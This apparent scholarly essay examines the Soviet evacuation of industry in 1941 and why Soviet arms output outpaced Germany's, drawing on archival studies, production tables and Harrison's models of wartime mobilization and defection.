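Germany could make more tanks and fighters in factories that were already running, but many Soviet plants and mines lay in the path of the invasion, including the tank and aircraft plants of Leningrad, Kharkov and Moscow and the mines and steelworks of Ukraine. In the second half of 1941, managers and workers took apart about 1,500 large enterprises, loaded what they could onto trains and sent it to the Volga, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Harrison roughly estimates that the evacuation may have involved up to an eighth of Soviet industrial assets.

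Historians who have worked in the archives have found little planning behind the evacuation, though they still think the Soviet Union could not have won the war without it. Earlier Soviet historians credited public ownership and planning for the evacuation. If they were right, it would be strong evidence for central command, since a government that had to bargain with factory owners could hardly have attempted it.

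### From the first orders to the mass evacuation

One of the first orders came on 23 June, the second day of the war, when Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank works in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. The next day he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armor moved out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and set up the Evacuation Council. The Council decided which enterprises to move, how and by what date. According to Edwards's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, the central committees in charge also sent plenipotentiaries (officials with authority to act on the center's behalf) to the places factories were leaving and the places that had to receive them.

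At first very little moved. Mukhin (2025), in *Все для фронта, все для победы!*, puts some of the blame on the Council's first chairman, Kaganovich, who also ran the railways. Mikoyan recalled that by early July Kaganovich was plainly not up to the job. Shvernik replaced him on 3 July, and on the same day the GKO ordered 26 weapons plants to move. The first aircraft factory began its move on 9 July. Mukhin dates the start of the mass evacuation of defense plants only to 10 October, 110 days after the invasion.

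Part of this delay was deliberate, because a factory produces nothing while it is being moved. Suppose a tank works would lose two months of output if it moved and three years of output if the Germans captured it. If the government has to choose now, it should move the works once the chance of capture exceeds 2 in 36, or about 6 percent. By that standard, Kharkov's factories should have left well before September. But Soviet leaders could also wait, and they had some reason to do so in Ukraine, where the Germans advanced more slowly at first and the army hoped to hold the line of the Dnieper. Waiting was a mistake only if it left too little time to get the factories out, as it did in several cities.

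The railways could not take everything at once, so the planners put the aircraft, weapons and ammunition industries first. In mid-August they asked the Council to postpone the plan for Moscow's engineering works until those industries had their new sites. Within each factory, managers tried to save the equipment the country could not easily replace. The Mariupol steelworks sent east a single rolling mill that filled 800 wagons, and later a press that weighed 2,300 tons. Factories near Moscow, which had more time, left behind only machines that were both obsolete and too heavy to be worth moving.

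### Whether there was a plan

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union had prepared for the evacuation. In *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, Samuelson (2021) writes that evacuation projects existed between the wars. They listed important factories near the border, within range of enemy bombers, and well-prepared sites in the interior that could receive them. But in *Современная отечественная историография и перспективы изучения промышленной эвакуации периода Великой Отечественной войны*, a survey of recent Russian work, Potemkina and Klimanov (2020) report that historians now agree there was no ready evacuation plan. In a separate article on the defense industry, Mukhin finds no comprehensive plan for industry as a whole or for arms production, and describes the whole evacuation of 1941 as improvised.

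The two claims are compatible. A project to move factories away from the border would have been little help in evacuating Kharkov or Moscow, which were hundreds of kilometers inside the country. Officials also had good reason to let such projects lapse once it had become treasonous to suggest that an enemy might get that far. Edwards attributes the lack of planning to Stalin, who feared that planning would encourage defeatism. Even so, managers in 1941 may have made some use of the old projects. Potemkina and Klimanov list the influence of prewar mobilization plans on the evacuation among the subjects that historians have yet to study.

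The Soviet Union had plans for switching factories to war production without moving them, but Mukhin shows that they were inadequate. Army artillery specialists complained in 1940 that the country's preparation consisted of a thick book listing which factory would make which weapons and shells. Factories received extracts from it, but those that had never made ammunition did not know what machines or materials they would need, or who would supply them. The state planning agency, Gosplan, was supposed to plan the war economy but had no right to see the defense plants' production figures. When the war began, shipyards asked their ministry how to carry out the plan, and the ministry told them to wait for instructions.

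The apparatus was also slow to adjust. Between 22 June and 10 August the government gave Gosplan's military engineering department 39 assignments, and the department completed one on time. That autumn the aircraft minister arrived in Ufa, in the Urals, at six in the evening and found the regional party office nearly empty and the first secretary on his dinner break, which ran from five to eight.

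### Three months of argument over one factory

Each factory needed a destination with floor space, power and housing. In *Эвакуация Московского автомобильного завода имени Сталина в годы Великой Отечественной войны*, Pyankov and Sushkov (2024) used the Evacuation Council's files to trace the search for somewhere to move the Stalin Automobile Works (ZIS), the largest engineering plant in Moscow and a major supplier of army trucks.

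On 16 July the ministry in charge of ZIS proposed dividing the factory among several plants in the Urals and western Siberia. Gosplan objected nine days later that the ministries for aircraft, weapons and ammunition had already claimed the best of those sites. It suggested that the Council and the four ministries agree on a list within three days, but they did not. In mid-August three ZIS engineers wrote to Stalin to complain about the delay.

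The director, Ivan Likhachev, meanwhile looked for a site himself. At the end of August he sent two engineers to inspect some customs warehouses in Ulyanovsk, on the Volga. The foreign trade ministry controlled them and did not want to give them up. Likhachev won over the regional party committee and then Gosplan, and on 11 October the GKO approved the move.

The decision took 87 days even though the state owned every building in the dispute. A centralized state has no private owners who can refuse to sell, but its ministries can obstruct one another in much the same way, and each could fairly claim that its own factories were vital to the war. Stalin could have settled the matter in July, but he had hundreds of such disputes to deal with, and this one was not settled until four days after German tanks had surrounded the armies defending Moscow.

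Workers began dismantling ZIS on the night of 15 October. The plan called for loading up to 300 wagons a day, but the most they loaded in a day was 273. The Evacuation Council blamed the railways for supplying too few wagons, and complained that wagons often went to whichever factory had the quickest people on site. But at ZIS there were usually more empty wagons than workers could fill, because heavy machinery takes time to lift. On 3 November, 417 wagons were ready and workers loaded 108.

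Trains that did leave often got no farther than the outskirts of Moscow, where some stood for 10 to 16 days. A total of 5,747 wagons had left the ZIS factory by 5 December, but only about 980 had reached any of their destinations. By then the GKO had decided to split ZIS into four plants, at Ulyanovsk and three towns in the Urals. Some of the equipment had gone by barge and was stuck in frozen rivers.

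After Moscow held, the GKO ordered ZIS on 6 January 1942 to start making trucks there again. Of the 12,800 machines that had left, 4,500 came back, some without ever reaching the east. Pyankov and Sushkov defend the original decision because nobody could have known in October that the city would survive. That seems right, but the evacuation also disrupted factories that turned out not to need moving.

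### From the order to the first tank

Ermolov (2010), in *Эвакуация предприятий советской танковой промышленности в 1941 г*, used ministry and GKO records to reconstruct the evacuation of Soviet tank factories. The table gives his dates for three of the moves, all in 1941.

| | Diesel engine shop of the Kirov works, Leningrad to Sverdlovsk | Tank works No. 183, Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil | Three light tank plants, Moscow region to Sverdlovsk |
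|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 5 July | 12 September | 9 October |
| Final order to leave | same order | 4 October | 19 October |
| Target for starting production | 1 September | 15 November | 25 November |
| Result | 204 engines by the end of the year, against a plan of 500 | First tanks on 8 December | First tank on 15 December |
| Employees who went | 3,260, the whole staff | 5,234 of about 21,600 | 3,513 of 11,527 |

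The diesel shop had the easiest move. The front was still some way off, so the shop's managers could load each section's machines together and take every worker. The last of 16 trains left on 23 July, and all had arrived by 15 August. Even so, the shop made fewer than half of the engines planned for 1941.

No. 183, which built the T-34, was a more typical case. The order to move it came on 12 September, when the Germans were about to surround the Soviet armies near Kiev. Half the machines and workers were to go first and start production in the Urals, while the other half kept making at least seven tanks a day in Kharkov. Officials had calculated that the factory needed 3,000 wagons and ordered wooden houses for 40,000 people. Ermolov admires the drafting of these orders but says they were divorced from reality.

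Three weeks later the GKO scrapped the two stages and told the factory to remove everything by 15 October. The tank minister, Malyshev, passed the order on with nine days left. He also brought the deadline for the first tanks in the east forward by two weeks. The Germans entered Kharkov on 25 October.

Officials who recorded the departure of Factory No. 183 reported that it had taken all its equipment except a few boilers, cranes and similar items. But only about 1,500 wagons of evacuated machinery reached Nizhny Tagil, although the original plan had called for 2,100 from No. 183 alone. At the end of December, 320 of the factory's wagons were still missing. Only 16 percent of its prewar manual workers and about 40 percent of its engineers and technicians had come. Managers filled the gaps with people from at least half a dozen other places, including 900 conscripted workers from Moscow.

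The 25 tanks of 8 December are weak evidence of recovery, because workers assembled them from parts made in Kharkov. Real production went so badly that the director lost his job in February. His replacement, Isaak Zaltsman of the Kirov works, raised monthly output above the Kharkov level in March. The factory therefore lost seven or eight weeks before it assembled any tanks, and about five months before it was making more than it had in the west. Harrison gives a similar figure, seven weeks, for the Kharkov tractor works, but he may mean No. 183, since Ermolov reports that the government broke up the tractor works and divided its machines among five other plants.

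Indecision delayed the evacuation of the rest of the Kirov works. Malyshev proposed moving its tank shops in early July. The GKO agreed on 11 July to prepare for the move, but then postponed the start indefinitely. It ordered an immediate move on 26 August, three days before the Germans cut the last railway out of Leningrad. Machines then had to cross Lake Ladoga by boat until ice stopped the traffic, and the GKO assigned aircraft to fly out 5,000 of the factory's workers. Some of the equipment and staff stayed in the city until the siege ended.

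In the east, managers took shortcuts that engineers would not normally have approved in peacetime. At the Chelyabinsk tractor works, which took in the Kirov shops, Zaltsman had machine tools set up in unfinished buildings, sometimes without concrete foundations. Another manager in Chelyabinsk told his colleagues that installing a large press for tank turrets normally took four to six months. They put camp beds beside the press, set a target of 17 days and had it running within two weeks.

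These factories all built on existing industrial sites. No. 183 moved into a huge railway wagon works that had its own steel plant, workers' housing and empty floor space. Chelyabinsk had been preparing to build heavy tanks before the war. By March 1942 all the main tank plants had passed their old output, which Ermolov attributes to the capacity of the plants that took them in and to changes in production methods.

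### Freight without owners

A great deal of freight went astray because, in the rush, workers loaded machines, metal, grain and cloth without papers, and trains lost wagons on the way. Potemkina (2023), in *Советский опыт управления эвакогрузами в 1941–1942 гг*, traced what became of this "undocumented freight". By 18 July, more than a thousand wagons of it stood on the railways. The government had just ordered 17 depots to store it, and within two weeks it needed 16 more.

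At first Gosplan tried to decide from Moscow how every item in the depots would be used. Regional governments were to report what each depot held, and nobody was to touch the contents without the cabinet's permission. The reports came in late, while factory directors pleaded for machines they knew were in a nearby depot. At the end of July a deputy head of Gosplan proposed letting regional officials hand out food and military stores. A month later he asked to allocate machinery without going through the cabinet. By October ministries could send their own people to the depots to pick out what they needed.

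Regional governments then wrote detailed rules. The rules in Penza, southeast of Moscow, reserved machine tools, metals, fuel and most food for the central authorities and left the rest to local trade officials. People still stole goods. Wagons stood at Ufa for four or five months, and railway workers made up a large share of those convicted of stealing from them.

This disorder also had a benefit for the receiving factories. Ermolov found that tank plants replaced some of their lost machines by claiming stray ones, so equipment that never reached its own factory was sometimes still used elsewhere in the country.

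Good managers could prevent much of this. The director of the Kolomna locomotive works, near Moscow, posted a representative at every station along the route, so he always knew where his trains were. His factory moved 2,590 machines and 4,840 employees to the city of Kirov with very few losses and soon resumed production. The railways as a whole were less orderly. Raizman (2026), in *Вопросы эффективности работы Наркомата путей сообщения СССР*, identifies signs of crisis in the railway ministry's handling of both army and evacuation traffic. Troop trains heading west had priority, so evacuation trains often waited on sidings.

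Historians draw opposite lessons from such episodes. Potemkina quotes the archivist Andrei Sorokin, who attributes victory to the extreme centralization and cruelty of Soviet rule. Oleg Khlevniuk argues instead that initiative from below corrected the mismatches that central planning left. The evidence from the depots supports Khlevniuk, because Gosplan's attempt to control them fully lasted about a month. But local initiative worked within limits set by the center. A director could find a warehouse in Ulyanovsk, for example, but only the GKO could make another ministry give it up.

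### Counting the factories and the people

The usual total for evacuated enterprises is 1,523. Potemkina and Klimanov trace this to figures for January 1942, which class 1,360 of them as defense plants. Mukhin gives about 1,500 large enterprises by the end of 1941, of which 1,350 were important for defense. Both sets of figures are probably the same count with slightly different rounding or dates. Edwards, however, describes all 1,523 as defense enterprises and dates their evacuation to 1941 and 1942.

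The total of 1,350 "defense" enterprises must include many steelworks, chemical plants and other suppliers. According to a recent official Russian history of the war, the rear regions received 122 enterprises from the aircraft ministry, 43 from the tank ministry, 71 from weapons, 96 from ammunition and 80 from mortars, or 412 in all. Shipyards and other military producers are missing from this list, but they could not account for the whole difference.

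It is also unclear what counts as one enterprise. ZIS left Moscow as one factory and became four. The three light tank plants from the Moscow region merged with two plants already in Sverdlovsk to form one. The Kharkov tractor works ceased to exist, but its machines went to five places. A historian who counts departures will therefore get a different total from one who counts arrivals. Potemkina and Klimanov add that researchers often do not distinguish evacuated enterprises from evacuated equipment, and that many files are still secret.

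This probably explains much of the disagreement over regional figures. One count has 667 large enterprises going to the Urals in the summer and autumn of 1941, and another has 830 by the autumn of 1942. Samuelson reports that archivists in Chelyabinsk have identified 329 in the southern Urals alone, far more than historians had assumed, but their figure includes parts of enterprises.

Estimates of how many factories restarted range from 1,200 by the middle of 1942 to more than 1,300. If 1,523 factories were moved, between 79 and 85 percent resumed work in some form. Nobody has explained what happened to the others. A factory could count as restarted long before it was working properly. One historian of the Urals tank industry dates that industry's full recovery to the middle of 1943.

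The number of people evacuated is even less certain, because few demographic records survive and many people fled without orders. Edwards gives a range of 17 to 25 million for the two years, and some estimates are as low as 10 million. Most evacuees probably had no connection with a factory. ZIS moved 14,166 people, including workers' families. If the average enterprise moved a third as many, which is probably too high because ZIS was so large, the factories would account for about 7 million.

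### What the move cost

The heaviest loss to many factories was skilled labor. ZIS had planned to move 15,000 employees but moved only 6,907. The tank ministry soon had as many workers as before, but nearly all the new ones were unskilled. According to Harrison, some factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because there was nobody to run them.

Housing was also inadequate. At Nizhny Tagil, builders had finished homes for 20,000 people by the end of February, half of what the plan required. Most of the new floor space was in dugouts, many of which flooded in the spring, and some workers ran away. Factory workers were still better off than other evacuees. Edwards describes women, children and old people waiting at stations for days or weeks, and epidemics that lasted for years.

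With so many factories in transit, the Soviet Union built about 3,600 fewer aircraft in the last three months of 1941 than it would have at the third-quarter rate. According to Harrison, industry delivered 39 percent of the planned aircraft and 24 percent of the planned aircraft engines in December.

The evacuation explains less of the collapse in basic materials. Between the first and second halves of 1941, supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third, machine tool output by two fifths, and iron and steel output by as much as half. Most of the decline came from the loss of territory, since coal deposits could not be moved. But the evacuation made the shortages worse by tying up railways that might have carried coal and by putting factories that needed a lot of power in regions with little electricity to spare.

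A second, smaller wave followed in the summer and autumn of 1942, when the Germans drove toward Stalingrad and the oilfields of the Caucasus. Much of the known freight was food and fuel. Officials had moved 152,800 tons of grain out of the Stavropol region, north of the Caucasus, by the end of September, and had saved 31,500 tons of oil products from Tuapse, on the Black Sea, by the end of August. The Leningrad tank plants also got permission to bring out another 1,500 machines that summer. The new offensive also endangered some places chosen earlier to receive evacuated equipment. The plan for the Kharkov tractor works had assigned part of its equipment to two factories in Stalingrad, which became a battlefield within a year.

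### How fast the evacuation was

The Soviet record is mixed on the first meaning of speed, the time a government takes to decide. Stalin created the Evacuation Council on the third day of the war, but the GKO took more than two months to order the evacuation of Kharkov's tank plants and nearly three to approve a site for ZIS. The speed from order to output was much more impressive. Eight weeks from a final order to the first tank would be quick even in peacetime, though the first tanks often used parts from the old factory.

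Fear of punishment, the power to commandeer buildings and the German advance all helped speed the evacuation. The advance gave everyone the same deadline, and where the Germans were farther away, ministries went on arguing. It is therefore hard to attribute the pace to dictatorship alone. Harrison also stresses the initiative of people who acted without waiting for instructions from Moscow, which is surprising because taking initiative could get them killed.

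The evacuation is weaker evidence about the third meaning, the share of an economy that a country can shift to war. Most of the best-documented cases were factories that already made weapons, so moving them kept the Germans from capturing or destroying military capacity but did not add to it. Some of the receiving plants did convert to war production, such as the wagon works at Nizhny Tagil, which became one of the largest tank factories in the world. But civilian factories across the unoccupied regions were also converting in 1941, and most of that work did not depend on the evacuation.

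The government was also partly responsible for the emergency. Before the war, Soviet officials had talked about dispersing arms production into the interior but did nothing, because expanding the existing plants in the south and west was always cheaper. If they had paid the extra cost in the 1930s, more factories would have been working in the winter of 1941 instead of being moved by train.

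## Why the Soviet Union mobilized faster than Germany, and at what cost

In 1942, with many of its factories only just unloaded from trains, the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks as Germany and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. Harrison concludes that Soviet industry mobilized faster because it had adopted mass production, while German industry and the German armed forces resisted it. But Soviet leaders took so much labor, fuel and steel from the rest of the economy that it nearly collapsed that year.

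### The size of the Soviet lead

The table compares output in 1942 with output in 1944, when total munitions output peaked in both countries. The last row uses Goldsmith's valuation of weapons at American prices, which Harrison reproduces.

| | Germany, 1942 | Soviet Union, 1942 | Germany, 1942 as share of 1944 | Soviet Union, 1942 as share of 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 6,200 | 24,700 | 34% | 85% |
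| Combat aircraft | 11,600 | 21,700 | 34% | 65% |
| Machine guns | 117,000 | 356,000 | 23% | 81% |
| All munitions, by value | $8.5 billion | $11.5 billion | 50% | 72% |

The Soviet lead was much smaller by value than by number. Goldsmith's figures put Soviet munitions output in 1942 about a third above Germany's, while counts of tanks and aircraft put it two to four times as high. Those counts leave out the 244 submarines that Germany built that year. Some of the other Soviet totals were for simple weapons. Soviet factories made 230,000 mortars in 1942, 23 times as many as German factories, but only 7,000 in 1944.

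Two estimates show that the Soviet Union made more munitions than Germany between 1941 and 1944, but they differ on how much more. Goldsmith's 1946 estimate is 11 percent, though he may have undervalued Soviet output because the Soviet government still kept the relevant records secret. *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison 1994) puts the difference at roughly 67 percent.

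### Harrison's argument by elimination

Harrison first tests and rejects the more obvious explanations. Soviet industry was not stronger than Germany's. Soviet workers produced less than German workers, the two countries made about the same amount of crude steel in 1940, and by 1942 Germany also controlled the factories of much of Europe.

The larger Soviet population also helped less than one might expect, because so many people had to work on farms. The Soviet Union had 49 million farm workers in 1940 and Germany only 11 million, but a Soviet farm worker produced only a third as much as a worker elsewhere in the economy, and the country needed nearly three fifths of its workforce to feed itself. When the army and the factories took people from the land, farms soon ran so short of labor that the government had to send some back.

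Forced labor does not explain the Soviet lead either. Soviet defense plants took on 853,000 workers through official channels in 1942, and only 68,000 of them came from the camps and settlements of the NKVD, the secret police. German arms factories relied on forced labor much more heavily.

Harrison then finds that the two countries' prewar preparation was about equal. Both were making munitions on a similar scale in 1940, and both had invested heavily in steel, fuel and arms plants. Their mobilization plans were full of gaps, and each had a reserve of badly used workers and machines. Output per hour in Soviet industry fell by about a fifth between 1939 and 1941, while output per worker in German munitions fell by a quarter.

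The Soviet Union put this reserve to use much faster than Germany did. Harrison (1998) estimates in *The Soviet Union* that Soviet defense output rose 3.7-fold between 1940 and 1942, while the number of workers rose by a little over half. About two thirds of the growth therefore came from higher output per worker. In Germany, output per munitions worker in 1942 had only just returned to its 1939 level. Harrison finds no difference in resources or preparation that could explain this gap, so he looks for the cause in how the factories worked and what the armies asked them to make.

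### Fewer types and longer runs

In January 1944 German industry was making 42 types of aircraft, 18 types of tank and armored vehicle and 26 types of artillery piece, while Soviet industry was making 18, 6 and 5 respectively. Germany reached similar numbers only after Speer's cuts later that year. Harrison thinks the gap is too large to be explained by any difference in how the two countries defined a "type".

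Soviet aircraft factories also built the same model for years. Between 1941 and 1945 they made almost 143,000 aircraft in 70 production runs, counting each model at each factory as one run. The longest, at Factory No. 18, produced 15,099 Il-2 ground-attack planes. But mass production was concentrated in a few programs. Eight runs accounted for three fifths of all the aircraft and averaged about 10,800 each, while the other 62 averaged 900.

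The learning curve gives a rough estimate of how much labor the long production runs saved. If labor per aircraft falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, the 10,800th aircraft takes about 45 percent as much labor as the 900th. A country that splits the same output among a dozen models loses most of that saving.

Soviet generals accepted less variety and slower improvement in their weapons because they wanted them to be cheap, sturdy and simple enough for conscripts to use in rough conditions. German officers refused to make the same trade-off until Hitler and Speer overcame their resistance in 1943 and 1944.

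Unlike most customers in a command economy, the Soviet army could also enforce its demands. Soviet managers commonly hoarded materials and inflated their costs, and households had to take whatever the factories delivered. But from 1939 the army had its own inspectors in every important arms plant who could reject finished weapons. Arms plants also had first claim on supplies. Much of their efficiency therefore came from special treatment that the government could not have extended to the whole economy.

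### How much mass production explains

Harrison argues by elimination, but his list of alternatives leaves out working hours. In 1942, value added per worker in Soviet engineering and metalworking was 247 percent of its 1940 level, but value added per hour was only 182 percent. Longer hours account for about a third of the increase per worker. The government obtained them by cutting holidays and making overtime compulsory, which has little to do with production methods.

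The two governments also divided their military budgets differently. In 1942 the Soviet Union spent 2.6 rubles on munitions for every ruble of military pay, while Germany spent 0.9 marks for every mark of pay. These ratios exaggerate the difference because Soviet conscripts earned very little. At American prices, the Soviet Union produced $1,100 worth of munitions per soldier that year and Germany $900. Even so, part of the German shortfall came from spending on men instead of weapons.

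Another difficulty is that the counts of weapon types come from 1944, but the Soviet lead was greatest in 1942. By January 1944 German arms output had more than doubled under Speer, despite the 42 types of aircraft, so variety cannot have prevented growth altogether. Harrison has better evidence for the earlier period in German documents collected by Overy, in which officials complained at the time about the cost of so many specialized and constantly changing weapons.

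The contrast between mass production and craft production is also too simple. Ristuccia and Tooze cite Philip Scranton's finding that true mass production accounted for only 12 percent of the value added by American metalworking firms in 1923. Meanwhile, German engineers had developed machines that could perform a sequence of operations at high speed and still switch to another product. In an earlier version of the study, *The Cutting Edge of Modernity* (2003), Ristuccia and Tooze did find that German investment fell short of the American commitment to mass production in some important classes of machine. Neither version covers Soviet factories, so historians cannot yet compare German and Soviet equipment in the same detail.

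Mass production was probably the main reason the Soviet Union mobilized faster. It fits the sharp rise in Soviet output per hour, and no other cause that Harrison considers could have produced so large a difference so quickly. But the difference left after he rules out other causes also reflects longer hours, simpler weapons and the effects of an emergency. It may also reflect prewar preparation, which he seems to have ruled out too soon.

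### What the 1930s contributed

Harrison later traced Soviet mass production to the 1930s. In the first years of the five-year plans, Stalin wanted factories that could switch to making weapons in a future war more than he wanted weapons right away. The defense industry received only 3.3 percent of industrial investment in 1928/29 and 7.8 percent in 1932. As Germany and Japan became more threatening, the government started using this reserve capacity at once, and the plan for 1941 gave the defense industry more than 30 percent of industrial investment.

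Between 1930 and 1940 Soviet industry built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft. Most of those still in service in 1941 were lost immediately or proved unusable. As a stock of weapons they were a poor investment, but Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, doubts that factories could have learned mass production before the war without building them.

Engineers in individual Soviet plants liked to improve the designs that Moscow had approved. Each improvement stopped production for a while, and an army mechanic could not be sure that a pin from one factory would fit a socket from another. In the mid-1930s the government forced most arms plants to adopt standard, interchangeable parts.

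Rearmament had also drawn in hundreds of civilian factories, which were already supplying ammunition, tank parts and special steels before the invasion. Munitions output in the third quarter of 1941 was two to three times that of the first quarter, before the evacuation and the loss of territory reduced it. No government can build and equip an arms industry in three months, so this surge must have come from existing plants and managers who had made weapons before.

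The mobilization plans were much less useful, as the army's complaints in 1940 suggest. But Harrison thinks they convinced managers that war was possible and that they would have to act as soon as it came.

By Goldsmith's figures, Germany produced 50% more arms per year than the Soviet Union in 1935–39. But most German manufacturers had no mobilization plan in August 1939, while many Soviet civilian plants had practice making weapons parts. The two countries had prepared to a similar extent but for different things, and this difference probably explains more of the Soviet lead than Harrison allowed in 2000.

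The Soviet Union made a serious mistake in not dispersing its arms production before the war. The First Five-Year Plan had begun to industrialize the Urals and Siberia, but in 1940 only 7 percent of Soviet aircraft factories were east of the Urals. By 1942 the share was 77 percent, mostly because of the evacuation, although the region already had steelworks and engineering plants that could take in the evacuated factories. Adam Tooze has written that if there was a true armaments miracle in 1942, it took place in the Urals.

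This mistake also weakens the usual defense of Stalin's industrialization, that nothing slower would have saved the country. Harrison (1990) points out in *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War* that the Soviet Union fought the decisive battles with at most two thirds of the factories and equipment it had in 1940. Slower growth with more plants in the east might have left it just as strong. But building in the east was expensive, so the government could not easily have done it while industrializing more slowly.

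### Dictatorship and the defeat of craft production

Harrison puts the two armies' different demands down to policy, but his account of the factories points more toward the system. He describes five stages in which the Soviet state overcame the craft tradition:

- In 1929–30, collectivization destroyed rural handicrafts.
- During the First Five-Year Plan, young workers in large factories revolted against craft customs, with official encouragement.
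- In 1935–36, the Stakhanov movement, a campaign that celebrated workers who far exceeded their quotas, attacked those customs again.
- In 1937–38, Stalin's purges removed many managers and engineers.
- The war then completed the process.

By 1940 only 2.1 million Soviet workers remained in artisan industry, compared with 5.3 million in Germany. An elected government could hardly have carried out the first and fourth of these stages, and in that sense Soviet mass production was partly a product of dictatorship.

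Hitler was a dictator too, but his regime courted skilled workers and industrial firms with large training programs. Trainees made up about 5 percent of the German workforce at the start of the war, and engineering still had half a million apprentices near the war's end. The regime could have closed workshops and arrested stubborn craftsmen, but it chose to win their support. American industry mastered mass production without a purge. Dictatorship gave Stalin one way to impose mass production, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

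The purges probably also hurt mobilization more than they helped it. Harrison lists them among the likely causes of the fall in Soviet productivity before the war. In a review of Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer's history of the Soviet home front, Haynes says about 35,000 officers were imprisoned or executed. Stalin's terror killed about a million people, supposedly to remove traitors before the war, but Harrison suggests it may have created more traitors than it killed.

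### An economy stripped for weapons

The table shows what happened to the Soviet economy as arms output rose, using Harrison's 1998 estimates at prewar prices. The output figures cover only territory under Soviet control.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military burden | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% |
| Military burden, less net imports | 17% | 28% | 56% | 51% |
| Total output (1940 = 100) | 100 | 86 | 66 | 73 |
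| Defense industry | 100 | 160 | 369 | 455 |
| Civilian industry | 100 | 88 | 40 | 43 |
| Farming | 100 | 63 | 39 | 44 |

The Soviet Union had about 65 percent less left after war spending in 1942 than in 1940. The population under Soviet control had fallen by only about a third, so the amount left per person was roughly half the 1940 level. Investment was too low even to replace worn-out equipment.

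Soviet officials calculated that defense took 57 percent of national income in 1942 at prewar prices but only 38 percent at current prices, because long production runs had made weapons cheaper while food had become more expensive. By 1943 weapon prices had fallen by about 40 percent, and food in the unofficial markets cost ten times as much as before the war. Prewar prices better show how far the country had shifted its resources, while current prices better show how hard it would have been to shift any more.

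The share of the Soviet working population committed to defense rose from 16 percent in 1940 to 52 percent in 1942. This counts soldiers, arms workers and everyone who supplied them, minus the contribution of imports. Over the same period, the defense industry's share of fuel and power rose from 19 to 75 percent, and its share of rolled steel from 13 to 49 percent.

Mobilization on this scale could not continue for long, because arms plants depend on the civilian economy. A tank factory needs steel, a steelworks needs coal, and both need railways and food for their workers. Soviet output of steel and fuel fell as much as output of consumer goods. If a government sends a power station's mechanics to a shell factory, shell output rises for some months and then falls when the power fails. By late 1942 Soviet industry was making weapons partly by wearing out equipment and exhausting workers it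 would need the next year.

Harrison calls the Soviet economy "excessively mobilized" and blames both the emergency and "the absence of institutional restraints". Central command made the rapid shift possible, but few people could tell the leadership that it had gone too far. Soviet officials understood the danger by the winter of 1941 and responded with crash programs for heavy industry and the harvest, but had too few resources to carry them through. It is therefore unclear how much less a more cautious government could have taken from the civilian economy with the German army outside Moscow.

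### Food, labor laws and deaths

Collective farming meant that peasants went hungry first, because the state took its share of the harvest and they lived on what remained. In 1942 farm output was about a third of its 1940 level by one of Harrison's estimates, but the state took 47 percent of the grain, up from 38 percent.

In 1940 the state took 38 of every 100 tons of grain harvested, and the countryside kept 62. If the harvest then fell in line with total farm output, those 100 tons would have shrunk to 33 by 1942, with the state taking about 15.5 and the countryside keeping about 17.5. The state's supply would have fallen by 59 percent and the countryside's by 72 percent. Outside besieged Leningrad, the towns had no famine like that of the First World War, although many townspeople were hungry.

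Harrison judged in 2008 that, purely as preparation for war, collectivization brought a net gain, though in 1990 he had emphasized the harm it did. It killed livestock and people, left farming less productive, and led some peasants in the west to welcome the Germans. Compulsion was also not enough to bring in the harvest, so in 1941 the government promised workers near the front a half share of whatever they gathered. The case for a net gain depends on assuming that peasants who owned their land would have stopped selling food, as they did in the First World War, and that no milder system could have prevented that.

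Compulsion had limits in the factories too. A decree of 26 December 1941 put defense workers under something close to military discipline. Each year about 200,000 people went before military tribunals for leaving their jobs, and those convicted could spend several years in prison or a labor camp. Over the war, according to Haynes, the state mobilized some 15 million people for civilian work. But huge numbers ran away. In 1943 only a little over half of the people mobilized for the economy arrived, and defense plants received 30 percent fewer people than the government had assigned them.

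Harrison doubts that such compulsion raised output much, except by convincing people that nobody could stand aside while others worked. Productivity in Soviet coal mines fell for the same reasons as in Britain, Germany and Japan, whatever the penalties. The government had no effective central system for dividing workers among the army, industry and farming until November 1942, when arms output was already close to its peak. Food was a more useful incentive than the threat of prison, and the state often gave larger rations to workers it valued.

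Living conditions in the industrial towns were terrible. Haynes gives the example of Kamensk-Uralsky, whose population doubled to 100,000 within weeks. The town had no sewers, and residents could visit the bathhouse once every 37 days. A factory in Chapaevsk had 40 spoons for 1,400 workers. In 1943, household consumption per worker across the country was down to about three fifths of its 1940 level.

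At least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely behind Soviet lines in 1942, or more than 700,000 over the year. A disproportionate number were prisoners in labor camps or people trapped in Leningrad, where the siege eventually killed about a million. Mobilization did not cause all of these deaths. The German army caused the famine in Leningrad, which would have happened however the Soviet government ran its factories. The camp prisoners, however, died in the custody of the Soviet government, which had decided to feed others before them.

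### Serving or defecting

Poor countries that suffered a serious invasion in the two world wars usually lost, either at once or after their economies had disintegrated. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, uses a simple model to explain why the Soviet Union did not. Citizens are either "mice", who serve the war effort, or "rats", who look after themselves, for example by stealing food, deserting or claiming a piece of the collective farm before the Germans arrive. Harrison assumes that people choose whichever role benefits them more.

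The gain from serving is a share in the benefits of a successful defense. It falls as more people defect, because the country produces less and is more likely to lose. The gain from defecting comes from stealing goods and from seizing land or equipment. The gain from stealing is high while thieves are few, then falls as they compete for a shrinking supply and the authorities crack down. Seizing land or equipment is worthwhile mainly if the enemy wins and lets the new owner keep it, so the gain from it grows as defeat becomes more likely. So as more people defect, the total gain from defecting starts high, falls and then rises again.

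The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Share of people who defect | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | 75 | 54 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Gain from serving, before the invasion | 60 | 54 | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Gain from serving, after heavy losses | 50 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Gain from serving, after slightly heavier losses | 46 | 40 | 28 | 16 | 4 |

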